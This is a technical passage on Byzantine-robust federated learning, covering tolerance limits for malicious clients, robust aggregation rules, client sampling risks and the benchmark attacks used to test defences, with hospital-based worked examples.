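As in the proof of the one-half limit, the argument uses two worlds that look the same to the server. The rare disease example is a simple version of this argument, with n = 20, f = 5 and B² = 2.

Five hospitals report cases for which the best value of the parameter is 100, and each has loss (3/2)(θ − 100)². Another five report cases for which the best value is 0, and each has loss (3/2)θ². The remaining ten have no cases, so their loss does not depend on θ. In the first world, the hospitals that favour 0 are Byzantine. The average loss of the fifteen honest hospitals is ½(θ − 100)², so the best model is 100. In the second world, the hospitals that favour 100 are Byzantine, and the best model is 0. Any model the server chooses is at least 50 from the best model in one of the two worlds, so its excess loss in that world is at least ½ × 50² = 1,250.

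The honest hospitals are also similar enough to satisfy the assumption. In the first world, five of them have a gradient of 3(θ − 100) and ten have a gradient of 0, so the average is θ − 100. The average squared distance from it is (5 × 4 + 10 × 1)/15 × (θ − 100)² = 2(θ − 100)². The honest hospitals therefore satisfy (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity with B² = 2 for any G, and the same is true in the second world. This calculation doesn't depend on the number 100, so if the Byzantine hospitals' claims were a million away from the truth, the assumption would still hold and the error would be much larger.

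Fifteen of the twenty hospitals are honest in each world, but ten of them have no information about the disease. That leaves only five informed honest hospitals against five Byzantine ones, so a collusion ratio of 25% can have the same effect as a ratio of one half. In general, if f honest clients have information about a parameter and n − 2f have none, the average squared distance is (n − 2f)/f times the squared average gradient. The assumption permits this if B² ≥ (n − 2f)/f, or equivalently if f/n ≥ 1/(2 + B²).

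Allouah and colleagues' own proof is slightly more complicated. They give the uninformed clients a loss with a small curvature, 1/K, and let the squared distance between the two groups' preferred models grow in proportion to K. At or above the limit, K, and therefore the error, can be arbitrarily large.

Below the limit, the dissimilarity assumption caps K. In the proof for the twenty hospitals with B² = 1, the ten middle hospitals have curvature μ/2, a quarter of the others'. These ten now pull the model towards 0, so the best models in the two worlds are at most G/μ apart. A model halfway between them has an excess loss of G²/(8μ) in either world, which equals the theorem's lower bound on ε when the error factor is 1.

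The theorem's limit is for the hardest problem with a given G and B. Other problems with the same G and B may tolerate more Byzantine clients, just as some attacks at a ratio above one half do no harm.

### Why real rules break down earlier

Allouah and colleagues also analyse gradient descent with exact gradients and an (f, κ)-robust rule, which could in principle reach the limit. If κB² < 1 and the step size is 1/L, where L limits how fast the average gradient can change, the average squared length of the honest clients' average gradient over T rounds is at most

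κG²/(1 − κB²) + 2L·(initial loss − minimum loss) / ((1 − κB²)·T)

The condition κB² < 1 keeps the error smaller than the gradient while the gradient is large. By the definitions of κ and B, the squared error of the server's combined gradient is at most κG² + κB²·‖∇L_H‖². If κB² is 1 or more, the second part alone can be as large as the squared gradient, so the combined gradient could be zero and the model would not move. If κB² is below 1, each step makes progress until the gradient is small enough for κG² to matter. Progress may be slow, since the last term of the bound is divided by 1 − κB². At κB² = 0.9, that term takes ten times as many rounds to shrink to a given size as it would at B = 0. It is an open question whether every robust algorithm has to slow down in this way.

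With the lowest possible κ, f/(n − 2f), the condition becomes f/n < 1/(2 + B²), which is the limit in the theorem. However, Allouah and colleagues knew of no rule with such a low κ. For the twenty hospitals with f = 5, the lowest possible κ is 0.5, which would allow any B² below 2. The trimmed mean has a proven κ of 4.5, so its guarantee requires B² to be below 0.22. For the medians, with κ = 9, B² must be below 0.11.

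Nearest-neighbour mixing hardly helps at a ratio of 25%. *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) gives an upper bound on κ after mixing. At this ratio, the bound comes to 8.7 for the trimmed mean, the medians and MultiKrum, so the guarantee still requires B² to be below 0.12.

Gaucher and colleagues propose a rule related to centered clipping and to the Huber estimator, a compromise between the mean and the median. They give its κ as 2f/(n − 3f), which requires fewer than a third of the clients to be Byzantine. The next table shows the largest number of Byzantine hospitals out of twenty for which κB² is below 1, alongside the limit for any algorithm.

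| B² | Limit for any algorithm | Trimmed mean | Huber-type rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

If B² is 0, the trimmed mean has a maximum of 45% and the Huber-type rule only 30%. Once B² reaches 1, the Huber-type rule has the higher maximum, so choosing between them by their published maxima could lead to the rule with the weaker guarantee for non-IID data. However, the trimmed mean's proven κ is only an upper bound, and a sharper analysis might raise the rule's figures.

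Barely meeting the condition does not guarantee a small error, because 1 − κB² is then close to zero. Gaucher and colleagues therefore consider rules with κ = c·f/(n − 2f) and require f/n < 1/(2(1 + cB²)), which keeps κB² below one half and the error within a constant factor of the best possible. For c = 3 and B² = 1, the requirement allows a collusion ratio of up to 12.5%, while the limit for any algorithm is 33%.

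### The difficulty of estimating B

These conditions are hard to apply because nobody knows B in advance. B depends on the honest clients' gradients at every possible model, and the server does not know which clients are honest.

Allouah and colleagues give B² = 2L_max/μ − 1 as a value that is always large enough if the clients' losses are convex. Here L_max is the greatest curvature of any honest client's loss, and μ is the smallest curvature of their average loss. In the two-client example, L_max is 1 and μ is 1/2, so the formula gives B² = 3 and a limit of 20%. Gaucher and colleagues cite a slightly better formula, 2(L/μ − 1), where L is an upper bound on the curvature of every honest client's loss. It gives B² = 2 and a limit of 25%. But the direct calculation showed that B² = 1 is enough in this example, which gives a limit of 33%.

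The gap could be much larger for realistic problems. With the second formula, the limit is μ/(2L). If the steepest curvature is 100 times the shallowest, the limit is 0.5%, and one Byzantine hospital out of twenty (5%) would be ten times that. One Byzantine hospital still might not ruin the model, because the true B may be far smaller than the formula gives.

The ratio L/μ also affects which training method is safe. Accelerated methods need fewer rounds than ordinary gradient descent when L/μ is large, but they are more sensitive to errors in the gradient. Using worst-case values of B and ignoring constant factors, Gaucher and colleagues find that ordinary gradient descent tolerates a Byzantine fraction of μ/L, while their accelerated method tolerates (μ/L)^1.5. For L/μ = 100, these fractions are 1% and 0.1%.

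The same clients can satisfy the condition with many pairs of G and B, because a larger B usually allows a smaller G. Choosing a pair with a smaller B raises the limit but may make the error bound very large.

To get approximate values for a digit classifier, Allouah and colleagues first trained the model without Byzantine clients. They then chose a distant second model, with every parameter set to 10,000, measured the honest gradients at 101 evenly spaced points on the line between the two, and picked the pair of values that gave the smallest error bound. This covers only one line through a space with hundreds of dimensions, so the clients may differ more elsewhere. The method also considers only values of B² up to (n − 2f)/f, the point at which f/n reaches the limit, so it can help to compare error bounds but cannot show that a given collusion ratio is too high.

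### Ten clients with one digit each

Allouah and colleagues looked for an early breakdown using the MNIST images of handwritten digits. They trained a logistic regression classifier for 500 steps with ten honest clients, which each had images of only one digit, and between one and nine Byzantine clients, which sent gradients with the signs flipped. The server used nearest-neighbour mixing followed by the trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median.

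All four rules consistently failed once the Byzantine fraction exceeded about 1/4. The experiment always had ten honest clients, so three attackers made up 3/13 of the clients (23.1%) and four made up 4/14 (28.6%). It did not test any ratio between these two. The paper's main text says the failure begins above 1/4, but its appendix says it occurs even before 1/4, which would mean with three attackers or fewer.

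As with the rare disease, only one honest client has examples of each digit in this experiment. Four Byzantine clients can outweigh that client on its digit, even though there are ten honest clients in total. This would explain why training fails well before half the clients are Byzantine.

Allouah and colleagues describe their theorem as the first formal justification for such early failures. I think this claims too much.

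The gradients of logistic regression are bounded in length if the pixel values are bounded, so the clients also satisfy the condition with B = 0 and some large G. For B = 0, the theorem's limit is one half, and below that limit the theorem predicts a large error that grows with f. The experiment fits the theorem in that the error became too large to be useful, but it does not confirm a limit of 1/(2 + B²) for any particular B.

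One quarter is not a general threshold either. In a least-squares problem where every honest client had a single data point, the trimmed mean with mixing converged under four attacks with three Byzantine clients out of ten. In another least-squares test, with twenty honest clients, the upper bound exceeded the loss of the untrained model above 1/4, so it was uninformative there. Allouah and colleagues attribute the high bound to loose constants in the proof.

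### Ways around the limit

Later papers mostly accept the theorem and add assumptions that exclude its hardest cases. One such assumption is that the starting model is reasonable. In the example of the two worlds, the error could be arbitrarily large because the two groups' preferred values could be arbitrarily far apart. Suppose instead that training starts at θ = 0 and no honest gradient there is longer than 30. The honest hospitals' gradient at 0 is three times their preferred value, so that value can be at most 10 away from 0. The server can then limit the damage by keeping the model near its starting point.

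The 2024 paper by Allouah and colleagues uses this idea in adaptive robust clipping. Before aggregation, the server shortens the k longest gradients to the length of the next longest, where k is 2(f/n)(n − f) rounded down. For twenty hospitals with f = 5, it shortens seven gradients to the length of the eighth. At least three of the eight longest are honest, so no Byzantine gradient can remain longer than the longest honest one. The paper shows that the method avoids the lower bound if the honest gradients at the starting model are bounded. If the start can be arbitrarily bad, the method has only the usual kind of guarantee. Clipping also adds 2f/(n − 2f) to the proven upper bound on κ, which in this example raises the bound after mixing from 8.7 to 9.7.

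*Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) also requires a bound on the differences between honest gradients only at the starting model, where some finite bound always exists. The convergence guarantee still depends on the size of that bound, so very different clients remain a problem.

Another approach is to make the clients' gradients more alike. If hospitals differ only in how common each diagnosis is, each can give more weight to diagnoses that are rarer in its own data than in an agreed mix. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) proves that the dissimilarity between honest clients then vanishes as each client's dataset grows. But reweighting can't make up for missing classes, as when a hospital has no cases of a disease or a client has images of only one digit.

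*On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson et al., 2026) derives the dissimilarity from a statistical model instead of assuming values for G and B. The model is linear regression in which every honest client's inputs are uncorrelated and have the same scale. Client i's expected gradient is then 2(θ − θᵢ*), where θᵢ* is the best model for that client. The difference between two clients' expected gradients depends only on their best models, not on θ, so B would be zero with unlimited data. With τ new samples per client in each round, B² is of order 1/τ.

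The condition κB² < 1 thus becomes a requirement for enough data, and with enough data the guarantee can cover any collusion ratio below one half. The amount needed can be large, because the required τ grows roughly in proportion to κ once κ is large. With the values of κ proven for the trimmed mean, each of twenty hospitals would need about 30 times as many samples per round if nine were Byzantine as it would if five were. More data do not remove the error that comes from differences between the clients' best models, and this error is multiplied by κ. Toso and colleagues prove a similar result for some nonlinear models if all honest clients' inputs have the same distribution.

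They regard the 1/(2 + B²) limit as sharp for the class of problems it covers but possibly too pessimistic for regression. Their assumptions exclude the cases that produce the limit, in which some honest clients have a steep loss and others a nearly flat one. Clients can often meet the assumption by rescaling their inputs, but not if an input never varies, as at the ten hospitals that never see the rare disease. The analysis also requires every client to take part in every round and to use new data each time, whereas a hospital would normally train on the same records many times.

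## The ratio in the population, in a round and in the server's settings

"20% of clients are Byzantine" may refer to all the clients registered with the server, or only to the *active set*, the clients whose updates reach the server in one round. The two groups are the same when twenty hospitals all take part in every round. But when a server samples a small share of a million phones, an attacker who controls a modest share of all the phones will sometimes control a majority of the sample. The server's aggregation rule must also be set to allow for a certain number of Byzantine clients.

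Most tolerance conditions apply to the active set, because the server combines only the updates it receives. A round can therefore violate a condition that the population as a whole satisfies.

### The chance of an unsafe round

Let N be the number of registered clients and F the number of Byzantine ones among them, and let n and f be the same numbers for the active set. If the server draws the n clients at random, all C(N, n) possible samples are equally likely, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A sample with exactly i Byzantine clients combines i of the F Byzantine clients with n − i of the N − F honest ones, so

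P(f = i) = C(F, i) × C(N − F, n − i) / C(N, n)

This is the hypergeometric distribution. Adding up these probabilities from the smallest i that violates a rule's condition gives P, the chance that a round is unsafe. If the server draws a fresh sample for each of T rounds, the chance of at least one unsafe round is 1 − (1 − P)^T.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 clients are Byzantine and the server samples 20 per round. The sample contains four Byzantine clients on average. If each draw is treated as an independent 20% chance (the binomial approximation), the probability that ten or more are Byzantine is 0.26% per round, and the probability of at least one such round in 1,000 is 93%. The exact figures are slightly lower, at 0.234% and 90.4%, because each Byzantine client in the sample leaves fewer to draw.

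The table gives the exact results for three tolerance conditions. The population as a whole satisfies all three, since even Bulyan's condition allows 249 Byzantine clients out of 1,000.

| Condition on the active set | Unsafe number out of 20 | Chance per round | Expected unsafe rounds in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f below n/2 | 10 or more | 0.23% | 2.3 |
| n ≥ 2f + 3 (Krum) | 9 or more | 0.93% | 9.3 |
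| n ≥ 4f + 3 (Bulyan) | 5 or more | 37% | 370 |

So Bulyan's guarantee would lapse in more than a third of the rounds, even though a Byzantine share of 20% is below its published maximum. Sampling 40 clients per round instead of 20 reduces the chance that Byzantine clients make up at least half of the sample in at least one of 1,000 rounds from 90.4% to 1.4%.

### Clients that come and go

The server may not control the size of the active set, because phones run out of battery and satellites pass out of range. In *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, Maric and Abbas model each client as taking part in a round independently with a fixed probability. They simulate 200 clients, 15% of them Byzantine. When each client takes part with probability 2%, so that about four do on average, the Byzantine fraction is at least 0.33 in more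 than 21% of rounds.

A smaller active set makes the Byzantine fraction more variable, but it does not always make an unsafe round more likely. With three clients, one Byzantine client is enough to reach 0.33, and the chance of having at least one is about 39%. With four clients, it takes two, and the chance falls to about 11%. With only one client, the chance is 15%.

Maric and Abbas stress that crossing a threshold removes a guarantee but need not make training fail. The outcome also depends on what the attackers send, how much the honest updates vary and how far training has progressed. In a simulation with the coordinate-wise median, attackers reversed the signs of their updates, and about a fifth of the rounds crossed the threshold of 0.33. The model's error settled at around 0.01 rather than growing without limit, and it was less than 0.001 when many more clients took part. This test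 is fairly mild, however, because the median's own limit is one half, so honest clients still had a majority in many of the rounds that crossed 0.33. Attackers with a majority could also do worse than reverse signs.

In the same simulations, skipping any round with fewer than eight clients removed the spikes in the error but slowed training. Holding updates until eight had arrived avoided most of the delay. With either method, a random group of eight still has about a 2% chance of being at least half Byzantine.

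These calculations all assume that Byzantine clients turn up as often as honest ones. If Byzantine clients take part with probability a_B and honest ones with probability a_H, the expected Byzantine share of the active set is roughly

F·a_B / (F·a_B + (N − F)·a_H)

If 200 of 1,000 clients are Byzantine and they are four times as available as honest clients, they make up half of the participants in a round on average. If honest phones take part in 10% of rounds and the attackers in every round, the attackers' share is 200/280, or 71%. Such an advantage is plausible because fake clients on emulators aren't limited by battery life.

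Attackers might also stay away, or behave honestly, while honest clients dominate, and attack only when few honest clients are present. A server that looks for suspicious behaviour in past rounds would then find little. The hypergeometric formula may greatly underestimate the risk from such attackers.

### How many clients to sample

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, work out how large a random sample of clients has to be for FedAvg with a robust rule in place of the average. Data and Diggavi had earlier assumed that Byzantine clients always make up less than a third of the sample. With 20 clients drawn from the population above, that assumption fails in about 8.5% of rounds.

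Let f̂ be the number of Byzantine clients for which the server sets its rule, and let q be the acceptable chance that some round contains more than f̂. Allouah and colleagues show that a sample of n clients is large enough if

n ≥ ln(T/q) / D(f̂/n, F/N), where D(α, β) = α·ln(α/β) + (1 − α)·ln((1 − α)/(1 − β))

D measures how far the assumed share f̂/n lies above the population's share F/N. The chance of exceeding f̂ is at most e^(−nD) in one round and at most Te^(−nD) over T rounds, and the condition is that this second bound is at most q. If the server assumed exactly the population's share, D would be zero and no sample smaller than the whole population would satisfy the condition.

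The condition involves both n and f̂, so the paper also gives two thresholds for n alone. Above the lower threshold, some f̂ below n/2 satisfies the condition. Above the higher one, the server can choose an f̂ for which f̂/n is within a constant factor of F/N, which gives the error bound the best possible order. The table gives both thresholds for 1,000 clients and 1,000 rounds, with q = 1%.

| Byzantine share of the population | Sample for any guarantee | Sample for the best order of error |
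|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 389 |
| 20% | 60 | 196 |
| 30% | 150 | 325 |
| 40% | 634 | all 1,000 |
| 45% | all 1,000 | all 1,000 |

A scheme's published maximum of 45% Byzantine clients may therefore be justified only if every client takes part in every round. At 20%, sampling more than 196 clients does not further improve the order of the error, which Allouah and colleagues call a diminishing return.

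These thresholds are conservative. At a Byzantine share of 20%, a sample of 40 nearly meets the 1% target by exact calculation, while the formula gives 60. The paper proves that its lower threshold is right up to a constant factor, but the constant is so large that, in this example, the proof that smaller samples fail covers only samples of three or fewer. In an experiment with 150 clients, 30 of them Byzantine, training for 500 rounds failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients, while the formula gives 57.

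Sampling also changes the ratio that the server's rule must tolerate. In another experiment, 15 of 150 clients (10%) were Byzantine, and the server sampled 26 per round with f̂ = 11 (42%). The lower limit on κ, f/(n − 2f), is 0.125 for 15 Byzantine clients out of 150 and 2.75 for 11 out of 26. Sampling reduces communication, but a guarantee that covers the worst likely sample is much weaker than one for the whole population.

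The analysis also covers FedAvg's local steps. If each client takes K of them, the part of the error bound that remains after long training is

165κ(σ²/K + 6G²)

where σ² is the variance of a client's stochastic gradient and G² limits the differences between honest clients' gradients. A client that takes more steps averages over more gradients, which leaves the attackers less noise to hide in. This requires a local step size small enough to stop the clients' models drifting apart. In tests with K between 5 and 35, more steps improved accuracy against the stronger attacks. They do not reduce the G² term, so they help less when the clients' data differ greatly.

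### Training through a Byzantine majority

A server can also limit the damage from rounds with a Byzantine majority. Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues do this by clipping in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (2023). In most rounds, a small sample of clients reports how much their gradients have changed since the previous model. An honest gradient cannot change much if the model has moved only slightly, so the server shortens any reported change that exceeds a limit proportional to the distance moved. It then aggregates the changes and adds the result to its running estimate of the gradient, so even an entirely Byzantine sample can shift that estimate only by a bounded amount.

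With a small probability p, a larger group of clients computes fresh gradients on all its data, and the result replaces the running estimate. This group must be large enough that the Byzantine share stays within the rule's maximum even if every Byzantine client is included. With five Byzantine hospitals and a rule that tolerates 45%, twelve of the twenty hospitals are enough, since 5/12 is about 42%.

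The method provably converges even if the server samples a single client, who may be Byzantine, but the permitted step size shrinks as unsafe rounds become more common. Allouah and colleagues object that the lasting error from differences between clients is also proportional to 1/p. To keep computation reasonable, p should be of the order of one divided by the number of examples per client, so the error could be very large for clients with a lot of data.

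Malinovsky and colleagues tested the method with 15 honest and five Byzantine clients, the same numbers as in the hospital example, and sampled four per round. Three or more of the four are Byzantine in 155 of the 4,845 possible samples, or about one round in 31. The Byzantine clients used a *shift-back* attack, in which they behaved honestly unless they had a majority, and then all sent an update that pointed back to the starting model. The model converged to the correct solution with clipping but stayed near its starting point without it.

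Every client in that test had access to the whole dataset, which is the easiest case. In the paper's other tests, with neural networks and non-IID data, no rule withstood the shift-back attack without clipping. Those tests used a version of the method that clips momentum updates and has no convergence proof.

*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025) restores the population's ratio by reusing old updates. The server stores the latest momentum vector from every client. In each round it replaces the vectors of the clients it has sampled, shrinks the others slightly so that old gradients count for less, and applies the aggregation rule to all of them. If five of 25 clients are Byzantine, five of the 25 vectors are Byzantine in every round, whichever clients are sampled.

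In the experiments with those numbers, each client took part with probability 10% or 50%. At 10%, Byzantine clients outnumber honest ones in about 7.4% of rounds. Methods that aggregated only the fresh updates collapsed within the first pass through the CIFAR-10 images. The new method, DeMoA, kept training and usually had the highest accuracy, but it performed poorly with some aggregation rules.

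The theorem for DeMoA covers far fewer attackers than these experiments. It requires the Byzantine share δ to satisfy

δ < min( 1/2, 1 / (60c(B² + α(1 − p))) )

where c is the constant in the aggregation rule's error bound, α is the momentum parameter and p is now the probability that a client takes part. For an example with B = 0, α = 1 and c = 10, Otsuka and colleagues reduce this to 1/(600(1 − p)) and call the condition mild, because it does not tend to zero as participation falls. But at p = 10% it allows fewer than two Byzantine clients in a thousand, while the share in the experiments was more than a hundred times as high. (A smaller α would raise the limit.) The evidence for 20% is therefore experimental, and none of the attacks was designed specifically to exploit the stored vectors.

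The method is also easier to use with few clients, because the theorem assumes that every client takes part in the first round and the server must store one vector per client. Both requirements are easy to meet with twenty hospitals. With a million phones and a model with a million parameters, the server would have to store a trillion numbers, many of them from phones that have not reported for a long time.

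### Setting the assumed number wrongly

Krum, Bulyan and the trimmed mean all need f̂, the assumed number of Byzantine clients, as an input, but the server seldom knows the true number f. In *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, Chen, Zhang and Huang examine what happens when f̂ is too low and when it is too high.

If f̂ is too low, even by one, the result can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose fifteen honest hospitals send 1, five Byzantine hospitals send −131, and the server uses the trimmed mean with f̂ = 4. The server removes the four highest and four lowest values and averages the other twelve. One of these is −131, so the average is (11 − 131)/12 = −10. The attackers can move the average to any other target by changing the value they send.

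Chen and colleagues prove that for every f̂ there is a rule that withstands f̂ Byzantine clients but no more. If there are more, training with that rule can diverge from any starting point and with any constant step size. But the coordinate-wise and geometric medians do not use an assumed number of Byzantine clients, so the server cannot set it too low.

If f̂ is too high, the server loses accuracy because the rule allows for attackers who are not there. Suppose all twenty hospitals are honest, fifteen send 0 and five send 1. With f̂ = 5, an (f̂, κ)-robust rule must return 0, since the five could be Byzantine and the other fifteen agree perfectly. The true average is 0.25, so the squared error is 0.0625, a third of the variance of 0.1875. These might be the five hospitals that treat a rare disease, and the server would ignore them.

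In general, if f̂ is at least f, the coefficient κ for the actual number of attackers is at least

f̂ / (n − f − f̂)

The table gives this lower limit for twenty hospitals.

| True f | f̂ = 2 | f̂ = 5 | f̂ = 8 | f̂ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 5 | possibly unbounded | 0.50 | 1.14 | 1.50 |
| 8 | possibly unbounded | possibly unbounded | 2.00 | 3.00 |

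When five hospitals are Byzantine, setting the rule to tolerate nine instead of five triples the lower limit. Chen and colleagues show that Krum after nearest-neighbour mixing comes within a factor of 84 of this limit, and that the error of a whole training run grows in proportion to the limit multiplied by G². A high f̂ therefore does not increase this error bound when G is zero.

Their experiments follow this pattern. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with sixteen clients and the trimmed mean, and the Byzantine clients sent random noise. The table shows the accuracy in per cent; guessing would give 10%.

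| f̂ | No attackers, strongly non-IID | No attackers, nearly IID | Four attackers, strongly non-IID | Four attackers, nearly IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

With nearly IID data, setting f̂ three too high caused a drop of less than two percentage points, while setting it one too low caused a drop of 50. Setting f̂ too high therefore does little harm when clients have similar data. With strongly non-IID data, however, setting f̂ to 7 when there were no attackers caused a drop of 22 points.

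The failure at f̂ = 3 is striking because random noise is a weak attack. The trimmed mean removes three values from each end, so a noisy value remains only if all four noisy values fall on the same side of the honest ones. That should happen for only about one parameter in eight, yet it was enough to ruin the model.

Client sampling makes the choice harder, since f changes from round to round. With 20 clients drawn from a population that is 20% Byzantine, the server must set f̂ = 9 to be protected in nearly every round, but a typical round contains four attackers. The lower limit on κ in that round is 9/7, or 1.29, compared with 0.33 if f̂ equaled the true number.

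Yi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Quantity-Aware Aggregation for Federated Learning*, measured the effect of this variation. They sampled 50 clients per round from populations in which 10% were malicious, and compared a fixed number of attackers per round with ordinary random sampling. On MNIST digits, under an attack that adds small noise to the average honest update, random sampling reduced the accuracy of the trimmed mean from 91.6% to 79.4% and that of Bulyan from 94.5% to 79.1%, but raised that of MultiKrum from 89.5% to 93.2%.

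FedRA estimates the number of attackers separately in each round. The server gives every client a suspicion score based on how far its update is from the others. For each possible number of attackers m, it fits one normal distribution to the m highest scores and another to the rest. It then chooses the m that makes the scores most likely, taking into account the hypergeometric probability of drawing m attackers. This worked better than a fixed estimate of 5, the average number per round, or of 15, which the true number almost never exceeds. The server still needs an estimate of the number of attackers in the whole population, which was correct in the experiments.

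### Headcount and claimed data

Even a correct count of Byzantine clients can understate their influence if the server weights updates by the size of each client's dataset, as FedAvg does. The server has to rely on the size each client reports. Suppose 5 of 20 hospitals are Byzantine and each honest hospital has 1,000 records. If the Byzantine hospitals each claim 3,000, they have 15,000 of 30,000 records, or half of the total weight. If only one of the 20 hospitals were Byzantine, it could reach the same weight by claiming 19,000.

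For a size-weighted geometric median, the limit of one half applies to this weight and not to the number of clients.

An inflated claim need not look suspicious, because honest datasets can vary greatly in size. In one experiment by Yi and colleagues, 3,115 clients had an average of 16 training images each, but the largest had 8,933. In a round with 50 clients, that client would make up 2% of the active set but usually have more than 90% of the weight. An attacker could claim as much data without exceeding the largest honest dataset.

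The experiments kept the proportion of malicious clients at 10% and varied the dataset sizes they claimed. Each attacker claimed the average size of the attackers' datasets plus some multiple of the standard deviation. With a size-weighted geometric median on MNIST, accuracy fell from 99.1% when they claimed just the average to 58.9% when they added two standard deviations and 19.2% when they added ten.

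The server could ignore dataset sizes, as Krum and the ordinary medians do. Clients' claims about their dataset sizes would then have no effect, but the server would lose useful information, since an update based on more data is usually more accurate. On CIFAR-10 with IID data, the best rule that ignored sizes reached 51% to 53% accuracy under the attacks tested, compared with 60% to 63% for FedRA, which uses them.

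Another option is to cap the dataset sizes that clients report. Yi and colleagues describe a method by Portnoy and colleagues that reduces the largest reported sizes until no 10% of the clients have more than half of the total. A limit on the attackers' share of the weight then becomes a limit on their number again, but a much lower one. For the twenty hospitals, the cap ensures only that any two have at most half of the weight. It also reduces the influence of honest clients that have a lot of data.

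FedRA instead makes large claimed dataset sizes harder to exploit. An honest client with more data should produce an update closer to the others, so the server multiplies the distances in the suspicion score by a factor that grows with the claimed size. The same unusual update therefore looks more suspicious from a client that claims a large dataset than from one that claims a small dataset.

The theorem for FedRA assumes IID data. If m of the n clients are malicious, it also requires that n be greater than 2m + 2 and that no malicious client claim as much data as the n − m − 2 smallest honest datasets contain in total. For the twenty hospitals with 1,000 records each, that total is 13,000. It could be far smaller if most clients had only a few examples.

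Non-IID data cause a further problem. An honest client with a large dataset of a single class also reports a large dataset and sends an unusual update, so FedRA may discard the client with the most data on that class. When attackers swapped the labels on CIFAR-10 images, FedRA's accuracy was 61% to 64% with IID data but 44% to 50% with non-IID data.

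## Fractions at which training fails in experiments

Experimenters train a model with more and more attackers and record the collusion ratio at which its accuracy collapses. In such tests, the median and the trimmed mean have failed at 25%, half their nominal limit, and Krum has failed even with no attackers.

### What the result depends on

Here, a scheme's *empirical breakdown fraction* means the smallest tested fraction of attackers at which accuracy falls below a chosen level. It depends heavily on that level. Parsa and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, with 200 clients. Under an inverse-gradient attack, the trimmed mean's accuracy was 71% with 10% attackers, 67% with 20%, 59% with 30% and 42% with 40%. The breakdown fraction is therefore 20% if failure means accuracy below 70%, 30% if it means accuracy below 60%, and 40% if it means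 accuracy below 50%. If failure means accuracy no better than the 10% expected from guessing, the trimmed mean never failed in these tests.

The ratio at which training fails also depends on the dataset and how it is split among clients. Parsa and colleagues divide the clients into ten groups, one for each class, and place each image in its class's group with probability q. They use q = 0.6 for moderately non-IID data and q = 0.9 for strongly non-IID data. The table shows the lowest ratio at which accuracy fell to 10% under the inverse-gradient attack. The tests covered ratios of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, so an entry of 10% means 10% or less.

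| Rule | MNIST, q = 0.6 | MNIST, q = 0.9 | CIFAR-10, q = 0.6 | CIFAR-10, q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 30% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Centered clipping | 30% | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| RFA (geometric median) | none | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Coordinate-wise median | none | none | none | none |

One column of this table can't be used to predict another. The geometric median fails at a lower fraction on CIFAR-10, the harder dataset, than on MNIST, but the reverse is true of centered clipping. With strongly non-IID data, centered clipping's breakdown fraction on MNIST is a quarter of its breakdown fraction on CIFAR-10.

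The number of clients also has an effect. With 20 clients, an experimenter can raise the ratio only in steps of five percentage points. With 200, the steps can be as small as half a point, but each client has about a tenth as much data, so honest clients differ more by chance.

Near the breakdown fraction, results can also vary between runs. Parsa and colleagues report that under one attack on MNIST with 40% attackers, Bulyan's accuracy averaged 50% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. Some runs must have gone well and others very badly, so an experimenter who trained only once could have reported either success or failure.

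Accuracy may be the wrong thing to measure. In one test by Li and colleagues, 15% of the clients were attackers and the loss rose to 100,000, the highest value on their scale, while accuracy stayed at 92%. Accuracy depends only on which class the model assigns the highest probability, and the attackers had distorted the probabilities without changing which one was highest. The model would have been useless to a hospital that relied on those probabilities to decide, for example, which patients need a second scan.

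Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, instead measure how much an attack lowers accuracy compared with training without attackers. This makes results on different datasets easier to compare, but it can make a bad rule look good. If a rule does no better than guessing even without attackers, and that accuracy is used as its baseline, no attack can lower its accuracy further.

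A defence that works at one ratio of malicious clients may also fail at a lower one, although the term "breakdown fraction" suggests otherwise. FreqFed, one of the defences that Yue and colleagues tested, sorts the updates into clusters and averages the largest cluster. When there are few attackers, it may group their updates with those of honest clients. Under one attack, FreqFed failed when 10% of the 30 clients were malicious, although on average over all the attacks it did well at ratios of 20% and more.

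An empirical breakdown fraction is only an upper limit on what a scheme tolerates in that setting, because a scheme that survives the tested attacks may still fail under others. In *Blades*, a set of benchmark tests by Li, Ngai and colleagues (2022), a defence called SignGuard blocked two attacks because the malicious updates had an unusual proportion of positive and negative values. *Blades* then altered the attacks so that this proportion looked normal, and they got through. The fraction of attackers that SignGuard appeared to tolerate had depended on the attackers not knowing how it worked.

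### The attacks used as tests

Most tests use the same few kinds of attack. In the simplest, attackers send large random noise, which easily ruins an average but usually lies so far from the honest updates that a rule such as Krum excludes it. In *sign flipping*, attackers reverse their own gradients to push the model towards more errors. In *label flipping*, they mislabel their training data and then compute the update as usual. None of these attacks requires knowing what the honest clients send.

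Two other attacks use such knowledge to stay close to the honest updates. In the first, ALIE ("a little is enough"), the attackers measure how much the honest values of each parameter vary and shift their own values by a small amount within that range. Each shifted value looks ordinary, but the attackers all shift in the same direction and can do so in every round. Noisier honest updates let the attackers make larger shifts without standing out.

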